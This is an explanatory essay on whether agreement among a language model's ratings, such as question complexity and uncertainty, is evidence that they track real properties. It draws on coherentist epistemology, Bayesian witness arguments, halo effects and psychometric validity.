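# Coherence among a language model's judgments as evidence that they track real properties

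## What coherence among a model's judgments means

Coherence is the degree to which related judgments fit together as they should, given logic, probability or known facts. A judgment is any rating, probability, choice or verdict that a model gives when asked about an item. For example, a researcher asks a language model to rate the complexity of 100 exam questions from 0 to 9 and, in a separate run, to rate how uncertain it is about each answer. Questions with high complexity ratings tend to get high uncertainty ratings too. The two sets of ratings cohere, since people are generally less sure of their answers to hard questions.

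This correlation might show that the ratings respond to something real about the questions. But the model has also learned from text in which words like "complex" and "uncertain" appear together, and that could produce the same correlation even if the ratings respond to neither property. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on reliabilism makes the more general point that a person's beliefs can all support one another and all be false.

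Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, ran an experiment similar to the case of the 100 questions. They had one large model judge some 12,000 multiple-choice questions for the level of education each required, whether it required deep reasoning, and how many steps it would take. They then measured the uncertainty of several models answering the same questions and marked the answers right or wrong. The marks are an outside measure, meaning a measure of the property that does not come from the model's own judgments. The case of the 100 questions has no such measure.

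### How a rating comes out of a model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the core of modern AI as training a predictor on a very large corpus. In an example from Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model is given "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's internal connections so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models build internal representations of patterns in the data during this process, such as word associations. In a second stage, post-training, developers refine the model with curated examples and with rewards, some based on which outputs people prefer.

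Neither stage has to include a lesson in measuring complexity. A rating of 7 is a next token like any other, and researchers can read it in more than one way. The simple way is to take whatever digit the model prints. A finer way uses the probabilities behind the digit. The model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

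$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) keep only the ten digits and average them, weighted by probability. If the model assigns probability 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "8", the rating is 7.4.

Researchers can also measure uncertainty in two ways. They can ask the model to state it, as a number or a phrase, or compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. Sychev and colleagues computed it as entropy, $u = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. A model that gives two answers equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), while one that gives them 99% and 1% has an entropy of about 0.06. The uncertainty a model reports can differ from the uncertainty its probabilities imply, so it matters which one a study used.

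### Four kinds of coherence

The research has no settled vocabulary for any of this. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found narrow definitions that cover different behavior and sometimes contradict each other. Most of the evidence nonetheless falls under four headings:

- *The same answer on repetition.* Asked twice in identical words, the model rates a question's complexity at 7 both times.
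- *The same answer after rewording* (rewording stability). "How complex is this question?" and "How complicated would you call this question?" both get a 7.
- *Obedience to logic and probability.* The model gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and no rain a 30% chance.
- *An expected relation between ratings of different properties.* The questions with high complexity ratings also get high uncertainty ratings.

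A model that gives the same answer each time a prompt is repeated may still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. Models usually choose each token by weighted random sampling, and Novikova and colleagues warn that settings that make this choice very random can make a model look more inconsistent than it is. With random sampling turned off, the same prompt should give the same answer every time, but that consistency is a result of the settings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested models in that condition and changed only the phrasing. The answers to up to 23% of questions still switched between right and wrong, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting answers. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) also distinguishes inconsistency caused by randomness from inconsistency caused by paraphrasing.

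Logical coherence is the strictest of the four because it comes with rules that any correct set of answers must obey. A consistency check tests a model's answers against such a rule. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) defines each check by two relations, $P$ among questions and $Q$ among answers, chosen so that whenever questions satisfy $P$, their true answers must satisfy $Q$. If a model's answers to such questions violate $Q$, at least one of them is wrong.

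Their example is a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through. If it gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. Passing a check proves much less, since a model that answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question passes every check that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to one.

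No such rule connects complexity with uncertainty. The expectation that they go together is an assumption about the world, and it has clear exceptions. "How many coins are in my pocket?" is a simple question, but a stranger can only guess the answer. A long sum takes many steps and may still leave a careful person in no doubt. On a set of questions full of such cases, a perfect rater's ratings of complexity and uncertainty would have no correlation, or even a negative one, so a missing correlation doesn't show that the ratings are wrong. Nor does anyone know in advance how strong the correlation should be, whereas the chances of rain and no rain must add up to 100%. If the true relation is modest, a correlation of 0.95 between the two ratings is a reason for suspicion.

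Two ratings can be related as expected even when one of them responds only weakly to the property it is named for. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), models rated stories for quality and narrative coherence, and some of the stories contained a sentence that clashed with the rest. The two ratings correlated at 0.33, which the paper takes as a sign that models associate the two concepts, "as expected". Yet most models' coherence ratings barely distinguished the stories with a clashing sentence from those without one. The best model separated them by an average of 1.66 points on a seven-point scale.

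### Tracking, reliability and validity

A judgment tracks a property if it changes when the property changes and stays the same when only irrelevant features change. For example, a rating that tracks the complexity of exam questions should rise when we replace a question with a harder one, but not change when we only rename the people in the question.

The term "tracking" comes from the theory of knowledge. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, describes tracking theories as ones on which a belief counts as knowledge when it is responsive to the truth. Robert Nozick's version has two conditions. Sensitivity requires that the person would not hold the belief if it were false, and adherence requires that the person would still hold it if circumstances were slightly different and it were still true. Barrington offers thirteen counterexamples to Nozick's theory, so tracking may well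 fail as a definition of knowledge. But measurement doesn't require knowledge. A thermometer is useful because its reading changes with the temperature.

A surface association is a learned link between words or text features that shapes judgments without responding to the property asked about. Associations in text carry a good deal of information about the world, so their contrast with tracking is easily overstated. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, describe word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that appear near it. Grand and colleagues (2022) drew a line from "small" to "large" in a space of such vectors. For many categories and features, the order of everyday words along lines like this one agreed with people's ratings. A model that relied only on such associations would rate mice as small and would nearly always be right.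 It would fail on a story about a mouse the size of a house, because the association concerns mice in general and not the mouse in the story.

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the extent that it captures the property it is meant to capture. A model that rates every question 7 for complexity is perfectly reliable, but its ratings provide no information about how complex the questions are.

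Psychologists disagree about what makes a measure valid. Cronbach and Meehl argued in 1955 that a theoretical attribute gets its meaning from a network of lawful relations to behavior, observations and other attributes. Yanitski and Westbury conclude from this that much of a score's meaning comes from its relations to other measures. On that view, if ratings of complexity and uncertainty correlate as expected, the correlation is evidence that both are valid. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* (2004) that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Their standard is close to tracking, and it seems the better one for language models, because a system trained on text could reproduce the whole network of relations from descriptions of it without any of its ratings responding to the item being rated.

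### What else could produce the pattern

The model's answers to the 100 questions may be correlated because they track real properties. The correlation could also come from a single overall impression, word associations, ratings copied from people, or earlier answers still in the model's context. Several of these explanations can be true at once.

If the ratings track real properties of the questions, they correlate because complexity and uncertainty tend to occur together in these questions. A high correlation alone does not rule out this explanation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, notes that raw correlations between scores for different traits mostly reflect real correlations between the writers' abilities, so they are not by themselves evidence of a fault in the rater.

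Alternatively, the model may form one impression of each question (say, "this looks hard") and express it twice. Psychologists call it a halo when one impression spreads over ratings that should be separate. Lin (2026) observes in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* that a model's global impression can spread coherently over all of a patient's symptom ratings, whether or not it is right. To limit this, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs. Asking the questions separately does not guarantee that the answers will be distinct, though. Martorell and Bianchi asked eight models to rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were, and compared each rating with internal signals for all four states. A rating was most strongly associated with the signal for its own state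 in only 9 of 32 cases. One model's happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the signal for interest and 0.10 with the signal for happiness.

Word associations require no impression of the item, and questionnaire studies show how well wording can predict the correlations between people's answers. According to Yanitski and Westbury, Arnulf and colleagues found in 2014 that similarity of meaning between items explained 47% to 79% of the variation in how strongly answers correlated in three samples of workplace surveys. A later model by Hommel and Arslan predicted correlations between new items from the text alone, and its predictions correlated with the real values at 0.59 for items and 0.84 for whole scales. Some of this relationship is legitimate, because two items that mean the same thing should get the same answer. But *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment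 in psychological questionnaires* (2026) raises the concern that similar items may draw similar responses without any real overlap in what they measure.

*COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026) shows the mechanism in programs that score speech by its similarity to questionnaire items. The depression and trauma questionnaires contain nearly identical items about sleep, so any talk of sleep raises both scores, whatever the speaker's condition. Lin simulated patients whose speech carried no information about their symptoms. The pattern of correlations among their symptom scores still correlated at 0.47 with the true pattern, entirely because of the items' wording. In real interviews, the pattern in the scores agreed with the pattern in patients' own reports, and it still did when Lin assigned each patient someone else's answers. Scores can therefore roughly reproduce how symptoms correlate across patients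 without measuring any individual patient's symptoms.

A model may also repeat what people have written about which questions are hard. This could make its complexity ratings accurate, but it is a poorer guide to uncertainty, meaning the model's own chance of being wrong, because the questions people find hard are not always the ones models get wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls models' abilities "jagged" because they excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks.

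The last explanation applies when both questions come up in one conversation. The complexity rating is then part of the text from which the model predicts its uncertainty rating. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested for this kind of influence by showing a model a previous judge's score while it graded an answer from 0 to 5. The answers were the same in every condition and the earlier scores were random, so an independent judge's average score should not have changed. The paper concludes that prior scores compromise independence. Asking the two questions in separate runs, as with the 100 questions, rules out this explanation but not the other four.

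### The statistics

Three statistics recur in the evidence. A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. It ignores levels, so adding two points to every complexity rating would not change the correlation with uncertainty.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a forecaster states and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

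The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures ranking. For uncertainty ratings, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Researchers commonly grade uncertainty scores this way, as *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) explains. Like correlation, AUC does not reflect the overall level of the ratings. In Lin's depression study, two models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80, but at the same cut-off one would flag 24 people in every 100 for depression and the other would flag 80. The patients' own questionnaires flagged 30.

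## When agreement between reports makes them more likely to be true

Two ratings that fit together are a little like two witnesses who tell the same story. Philosophers have argued about such witnesses since the 1940s because of coherentism, the theory that a belief is justified by its fit with a person's other beliefs. If agreement alone could make doubtful witnesses credible, fit alone might justify a system of beliefs. The dispute led to proofs about when agreement is evidence, which hold for reports of any kind, including a language model's ratings.

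### The witness argument

In a 1946 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes, C. I. Lewis considers several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may do little to confirm the story, which may also be improbable to begin with. Together, though, the reports can make it very probable. A false witness could tell any of a great many stories, so "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". Lewis added that agreement can't make the reports credible unless each has some credibility of its own.

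Laurence BonJour rejected that condition in 1985. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, quotes BonJour's claim that this would hold even for witnesses whom everyone knows to be habitual liars.

Michael Huemer in 1997 and Erik Olsson in 2002 turned the disagreement into mathematics. Let $A$ be the story, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ stand for the facts that the first and second witness report it. A witness has no individual credibility if the report leaves the probability of the story where it was:

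$$P(A \mid E_1) = P(A), \qquad P(A \mid E_2) = P(A)$$

The witnesses are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the story is true, one report tells us nothing more about whether the other will occur:

$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) = P(E_2 \mid A), \qquad P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A) = P(E_2 \mid \neg A)$$

Reports can be conditionally independent and still be correlated. *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston 2021) gives the example of a bathroom leak. If Poston's son reports the leak, Poston's daughter is more likely to report it too, because both respond to the leak. Conditional independence only rules out a further link between the two reports.

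BonJour's claim, put this way, is that both conditions can hold while $P(A \mid E_1, E_2) > P(A)$. They can't. By Bayes's theorem,

$$P(A \mid E_1) = \frac{P(A)\,P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1)}$$

If the left side equals $P(A)$, then $P(E_1 \mid A) = P(E_1)$. But $P(E_1)$ is a weighted average of the report's probability when the story is true and its probability when the story is false, so those two probabilities must be equal as well. Call their common value $k_1$, and let $k_2$ be the same thing for the second witness. Conditional independence allows us to multiply the chances of the two reports, which gives

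$$P(A \mid E_1, E_2) = \frac{P(A)\,k_1 k_2}{P(A)\,k_1 k_2 + P(\neg A)\,k_1 k_2} = P(A)$$

The same cancellation occurs with any number of worthless witnesses, meaning witnesses who report the story as often when it is false as when it is true. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) describes two such witnesses, Tim and Tam, who each flip a coin and report an event if the coin lands heads. If both coins land heads, their reports agree, but this has no bearing on whether the event occurred.

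Now suppose that the witnesses are poor but not worthless. The story has a prior probability of 0.10, and each witness reports it with a chance of 0.6 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. One report raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.6}{0.10 \times 0.6 + 0.90 \times 0.3} = 0.18$$

A second independent report raises it to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.6^2}{0.10 \times 0.6^2 + 0.90 \times 0.3^2} = 0.31$$

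The odds that the story is true start at 1 to 9, and each independent report doubles them, because a report is twice as likely if the story is true as if it is false. Ten such reports would raise the probability to 0.99. But if the second witness copies the first, the second report will occur whether or not the story is true, so it adds no evidence.

| Reports received | Probability of the story |
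|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| One | 0.18 |
| Two, independent | 0.31 |
| Two, where the second witness copies the first half the time | 0.21 |
| Two, where the second witness always copies the first | 0.18 |
| Two, independent but uninformative | 0.10 |

### Replies on behalf of coherence

One report makes the story in this example more probable, though still far more likely to be false than true. Roche argues that BonJour had witnesses like these in mind. On this reading, a witness has no credibility if the story's probability after the report is 0.5, and negative credibility if it is lower. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness is as likely to be a truth-teller as a liar who accuses one of the nine innocent suspects at random. A witness is then nine times as likely to accuse Smith if Smith is guilty as if Smith is innocent. One accusation raises the probability of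 Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.9. To be worthless in Huemer and Olsson's sense, a witness would have to be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

So BonJour and the theorem may not conflict. But this reconciliation grants everything Lewis asked for, since each accusation now raises the probability on its own. Roche replies that a coherentist can accept this, because raising the probability of a belief is not the same as justifying it. A clairvoyant who is reliable but has no evidence of it may hold beliefs that are probably true but unjustified. That distinction matters to a theory of justification, but we want to know how likely the ratings are to be true.

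Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, withdrew the earlier refutation. The new argument keeps the requirement that neither report alone changes anything, but replaces conditional independence with a different condition:

$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) > P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A)$$

A second report makes a story more likely to be true only if, given the first report, the second is more likely when the story is true than when it is false. In an artificial example, two witnesses each report the story half the time, whether or not it is true. When it is true, either both report it or neither does, and when it is false, exactly one does. Learning that one particular witness reported the story therefore doesn't change how likely it is to be true, but learning that the other did too shows that it is true.

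Unfortunately, we can be just as sure that the story is true if neither witness reports it. Huemer shows that whenever the assumptions hold, the story becomes more probable, though not always certain, if neither witness reports it. His remedy is to count a report as having no credibility alone if it changes nothing *when the other witness fails to confirm it*. But a report that changes nothing when unconfirmed and raises the probability when confirmed must raise it somewhat before we hear from the other witness, so it does have some credibility alone in the original sense.

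Poston accepts the theorem but disputes what it implies about the order in which people learn things. One night Poston saw a curious shadow in a toddler's bedroom. A day later the toddler said something like "snake", and a few days after that an older child, apparently playing, said "Oh, it's a snake". No single clue changed what Poston believed, but together they prompted a search, which turned up a snake. Poston argues that the coherence of the clues changed how strongly each one counted as evidence. A critic can answer that each clue had already raised the probability a little. Poston replies that a rational person need not have changed their estimate after each clue. But one of the models Poston offers in support requires someone to begin certain that the reports are random and then abandon that certainty, which ordinary updating by Bayes's theorem never allows.

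Poston also tries a method without probabilities, Paul Thagard's ECHO, which scores a set of accepted and rejected claims by how many explanatory links and conflicts it satisfies. With one witness, "truthful" and "misleading" tie at 2 points. With two agreeing witnesses who have had no observed contact, the view that both are truthful and independent gets the top score of 12, which resembles BonJour's result. The view that both are misleading and in collusion gets 11, and the one-point gap is entirely due to the lack of observed contact. Two ratings from one language model are obviously connected, so that gap disappears and the two explanations tie.

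### Measures of coherence and what they can indicate

Witnesses who repeat the same claim are the simplest case. For claims that merely fit together, philosophers have proposed measures of coherence, and none has won general acceptance. Tomoji Shogenji's, from 1999, is

$$C(A,B) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

Shogenji's measure divides the probability that both claims are true by what that probability would be if the claims were independent. A value of 1 means they are independent, and a higher value means that each claim makes the other more likely. If two witnesses accuse the same one of ten equally likely suspects, the value is 0.1/0.01, or 10. If both say only that the culprit is one of the same three suspects, it is 0.3/0.09, or about 3.3. A rival measure from Glass and Olsson divides $P(A \wedge B)$ by $P(A \vee B)$ and gives 1 in both cases, because the witnesses agree completely.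 Olsson has suggested that this second measure shows how far reports agree, while Shogenji's shows how striking their agreement is.

Striking agreement can be evidence that the witnesses are reliable. Olsson and Schubert (2007), in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, call a measure reliability conducive if more coherence, by that measure, results in a higher probability that the sources are reliable. Poston describes a model of Olsson's in which this happens. Two witnesses are either both perfectly reliable or both guessing, with a 0.2 chance that they are reliable, and there are ten equally likely suspects. The first witness names Forbes. This doesn't change the chance that the witnesses are reliable, because a reliable witness and a guesser each had a 0.1 chance of naming him. The second witness also names Forbes. Both witnesses would name him with probability 0.1 if they were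 reliable and 0.01 if they were guessing, so the chance that they are reliable rises to 0.71. With only two suspects, where the agreement is less striking, it would rise to 0.33.

Olsson and Schubert found that Shogenji's measure is reliability conducive in the most basic case, while several others are not. In *Coherence and Reliability*, Schubert (2011) extended the result to reports that need not be equivalent. The four measures that were reliability conducive there all rank cases in the same order as Shogenji's. But in *Is coherence conducive to reliability?*, Schubert (2012) proved that no measure of coherence is reliability conducive in general.

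Olsson proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that more coherent reports are more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible. The only exceptions are measures that give every pair of identical reports the same score, whatever their content. In the Forbes case, for example, if the chance that the witnesses are reliable is 0.2, their agreement makes the probability of Forbes's guilt 0.74 with ten suspects and 0.67 with two. If the chance is 0.05, the probabilities are 0.41 and 0.55. So whichever of the two agreements a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more likely to be true at one of these levels of reliability.

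One might object that this comparison is unfair, since Forbes starts out as a likelier culprit when there are only two suspects. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, remove that difference. They compare two sets of three reports, and in both sets the prior probability that all three are true is 0.05. The sets differ in how likely it is that one, two or three of the reports are false: 0.30, 0.10 and 0.55 in one set, and 0.20, 0.70 and 0.05 in the other. If $a_i$ is the prior probability that exactly $i$ reports are false, the probability that all three are true, once the witnesses have made them, is

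$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 + a_3 x^3}$$

where $x$ is the chance of a report when the claim is false divided by its chance when the claim is true. With good witnesses ($x = 0.1$), the sets come out at 0.61 and 0.65. With the poor witnesses from the worked example ($x = 0.5$), they come out at 0.17 and 0.15, so the order reverses. When witnesses are good, the main danger is a single false report. Poor witnesses make two false reports a serious danger too, and that is much likelier in the second set.

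Several philosophers, including Douven and Meijs, dispute what such proofs hold equal. Huemer, for example, would compare only sets in which each individual claim also has the same prior probability, and the proof fails under that restriction. Olsson warns in his Stanford Encyclopedia entry that if enough is held equal, coherence will lead to truth by definition. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, instead rank one set as more coherent than another only when it gives the greater relative boost in confidence at every level of reliability, and they leave other pairs unranked.

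The theorems show only that higher coherence does not guarantee higher probability. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the two went together in most cases, for almost every established measure of coherence. But how much a given degree of coherence should raise our confidence depends on how the reports came about.

### Coherent systems that are false

Coherentism also faces two older objections. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it can't show that they have any connection with the world. The alternative-systems objection is that for any coherent system, there could be others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it.

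Both have exact counterparts in the case of the 100 exam questions. If we keep each pair of ratings together but assign the pairs to the questions at random, the correlation between complexity and uncertainty doesn't change, although the ratings no longer have anything to do with the questions. The correlation also stays the same if we subtract every rating from 9, which turns the easiest questions into the hardest and the most certain answers into the least certain. So we can't use the correlation to decide which of the three sets of ratings to believe.

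Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. Thagard's theory gives observation reports some acceptability of their own. BonJour required a belief system to attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs, such as perceptual ones, and argued that a system that keeps meeting this requirement and stays coherent over the long run is likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that such theories often count as weak foundationalism, on which coherence can strengthen credibility that beliefs already have but can't create it. For ratings, the natural equivalent is an outside measure. If we mark the model's answers right or wrong, as Sychev and colleagues did, we can tell its original uncertainty ratings from the shuffled and reversed ones, provided the original ratings had some relation to its errors.

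### One model instead of several witnesses

Bovens and Hartmann use a detective story to explain what independence requires. One source reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together, but their coherence is no evidence that they are true if the sources conferred, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest. Bovens and Hartmann write in the 2006 paper that sources that act in unison are indistinguishable from a single source. Huemer makes the same point with one witness who asserts a claim twice.

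Two ratings from one language model can share a cause, such as a halo effect, even when they come from separate runs. For instance, if technical vocabulary makes a question look hard to the model, its ratings of complexity and chance of error may both go up, regardless of the question's actual difficulty. The ratings would then be correlated even among questions of equal complexity and equal chance of error, which violates conditional independence.

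Suppose the story in the worked example is "this question is complex", and the model forms an impression of difficulty with a probability of 0.6 if the question is complex and 0.3 if it isn't. If every rating merely expresses that impression, a hundred agreeing ratings raise the probability that the question is complex only to 0.18, the same as one rating does. Getting the same answer from repeated samples is limited in the same way to the extent that the samples share their errors. If the ratings share only part of their cause, the probability lies between its values for copied and independent ratings.

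The ratings in this example are still some evidence of complexity, because the impression behind them does respond to it, though weakly. That holds for one rating or a hundred. But their common cause removes Lewis's reason for finding agreement impressive, which is that false witnesses who choose their stories independently will rarely agree. Two ratings based on the same mistaken impression will agree nearly every time.

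### How much likelier coherence is under tracking

What we need to compare, then, is how likely coherence would be if the ratings tracked the properties and how likely it would be if they came from surface association. Write $T$ for tracking, $S$ for surface association and $C$ for the observed coherence. Bayes's theorem gives

$$\frac{P(T \mid C)}{P(S \mid C)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(C \mid T)}{P(C \mid S)}$$

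The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose for simplicity that these are the only two explanations and that we initially consider them equally likely. If coherence has a chance of 0.9 under tracking and 0.8 under surface association, observing it raises the probability of tracking from 0.5 to only 0.53. If its chance under surface association is instead 0.2, the probability of tracking rises to 0.82. The increase is larger in the second case only because coherence is less likely under surface association.

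Even if accurate ratings would show the expected pattern with probability 0.9, the pattern is weak evidence of accuracy when inaccurate ratings would be about as likely to show it. This may be the case for pairs of ratings like complexity and uncertainty. Lin's simulated patients, whose speech carried no information about their symptoms, still got scores whose correlations partly matched the true pattern.

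Incoherence can be more informative than coherence. Suppose ratings have a 0.9 chance of being coherent if the model tracks the property and a 0.8 chance if it relies on surface association. If the prior probability of tracking is 0.5, coherent ratings raise it to 0.53, while incoherent ratings lower it to 0.33. A consistency check can therefore be worth running even when passing it proves little. The result also depends on the prior. If the two chances are 0.9 and 0.2, someone who gives tracking a prior probability of only 0.1 should raise it to 0.33 after observing coherence, and so should still think surface association more likely.

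We also can't multiply the ratio each time another pair of ratings coheres. If word associations link "complex" with "uncertain", they probably link both with "difficult", so a third rating that fits the other two is almost as predictable as the second was. It is more useful to test cases where word association and tracking real properties predict different ratings, such as questions that are plainly worded but very hard to answer.

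These figures are illustrative, and in practice both chances have to be estimated. Tracking and surface association can also both affect the same rating. The formula still shows that an experiment has to compare the two chances.

### Whether truths form a coherent whole

The argument so far has assumed that accurate judgments fit together, so that coherence is likely if a model's judgments track real properties. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) questions whether this assumption holds in every domain. The paper starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that "all the true things are connected in the world", whereas lies don't fit in. If so, a model might use the connections to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data.

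Queloz distinguishes consistency, which is the absence of contradiction, from coherence, in which truths also support one another. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher illustrated coherence with a three-by-three grid that contains exactly one x. If we know that the x is not in the top row, the bottom row, or the right-hand square of the middle row, we can work out that it is not in the right-hand column. Facts about geography are also connected. For example, if Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris.

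Falsehoods can also support one another. Queloz considers a detective whose witnesses have colluded. Their story is likely to eventually contradict something the detective has established beyond doubt, which can discredit the rest of it. When two accounts are equally coherent, sources that we have special reason to trust can help us choose between them. This is another reply to the alternative-systems objection, and like the others it relies on something besides coherence. Queloz adds that a model can produce coherent output without using the connections between facts to produce it, and thinks current training probably encourages such use only indirectly and to a limited extent.

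Values pose a harder problem. Value pluralists, such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, hold that there are several distinct values, that some of them conflict by nature, and that no common scale or general rule of priority resolves every conflict. Queloz concludes that if they are right, truths about values need not form a coherent system. Consider a lie that would protect a friend's feelings. We ought to tell it for the sake of the friend's well-being, and we ought not to for the sake of honesty. Both beliefs can be true, and whichever we act on, we regret not acting on the other. When two beliefs about geography conflict, however, at least one is wrong, and we should lose confidence in both until we find the error.

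Pluralism is contested. Utilitarians hold that utility is the only value, so every apparent conflict between values is really a question of how much utility each option would produce. Kantians hold that genuine moral obligations never conflict. Coherence is also incomplete outside ethics. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright describes science as a patchwork of models, though Queloz notes that truths within a discipline still largely fit together and that the models all describe one material world.

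If pluralists are right that some values really conflict, perfect coherence among a model's value judgments could be evidence against tracking, with a likelihood ratio below 1. A model whose judgments left out the conflict between honesty and kindness would be more coherent than one that tracked both values. Queloz criticizes a project that extracted moral requirements from a model and filtered them for consistency, because the filter may remove real conflicts.

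## What a correlation between two ratings can show

If accurate ratings of complexity and uncertainty should correlate, we still need to know how strongly, and what to conclude when the observed ratings correlate more strongly than that. Psychologists faced this problem with people's ratings of one another long before it arose for language models.

### Thorndike's halo

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that raters' scores for quite different qualities were too closely correlated. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reports that when one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those of leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character. Eight judges' ratings of the men's general ability as officers also correlated at 0.67 on average with their ratings of flying ability, a far more specialized skill. Thorndike's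 explanation was that a judge thinks of a man as good or inferior in general and lets that feeling influence every separate rating, a tendency known as the halo effect.

The weak point in Thorndike's argument is his claim that the correlations were too high. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, observe that he compared them only with common sense about what they ought to be. Common sense is a good enough guide for a teacher's intelligence and voice quality, which correlated at 0.63 in his data, but a poor one for intelligence and leadership, which may well go together.

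### A network of expected relations

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, ask how to validate a test when no fully trustworthy standard exists to compare it with. They call the attribute the test should measure a construct, and the relations that give it its meaning a nomological network. Researchers assess a test's construct validity by checking its scores against the network's predictions.

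"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Equally important, they find almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

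The evidence in this example comes from sweat, shocks and other people's opinions. A network built entirely from one model's ratings would lack that variety. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even among psychologists, few have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

Cronbach and Meehl also saw that a correlation can be suspiciously high. Test makers first choose items for children's intelligence tests partly because older children do better on them. But an item that had a 0.95 correlation with age among elementary school children would be suspect, since it would measure little except age.

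### Several properties measured by several methods

Campbell and Fiske argue that every score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it, so we can't separate the two with only one method. They therefore recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in a table. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is a lower correlation between measures of different traits than between measures of the same trait.

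The table below applies this to exam questions, using invented figures. One method is to ask a model to rate each question's complexity and uncertainty. The other uses outside measures, with complexity measured by the number of steps in a worked solution and uncertainty by the share of wrong answers over many attempts. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, and the bold figures are correlations between two measures of the same property.

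| | Complexity rating | Uncertainty rating | Number of steps | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity rating | (0.90) | | | |
| Uncertainty rating | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| Number of steps | **0.45** | 0.40 | (0.95) | |
| Error rate | 0.20 | **0.25** | 0.35 | (0.85) |

Both bold figures are well above zero, which is convergent evidence. The discriminant evidence is worse, because the uncertainty rating correlates more strongly with the number of steps (0.40) than with the error rate (0.25), so it looks like a second complexity rating. The two ratings also correlate with each other at 0.70, while the outside measures correlate at only 0.35. A researcher who had only the 0.70 might have taken it as evidence that the ratings track real properties.

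Campbell and Fiske say that each bold figure should be higher than the other correlations between a rating and an outside measure in its row and column. Ideally, it should also be higher than the correlations between different properties measured by the same method, though they found that real data seldom meet this standard. With three or more properties, the pattern of correlations among them should be similar whichever methods we use.

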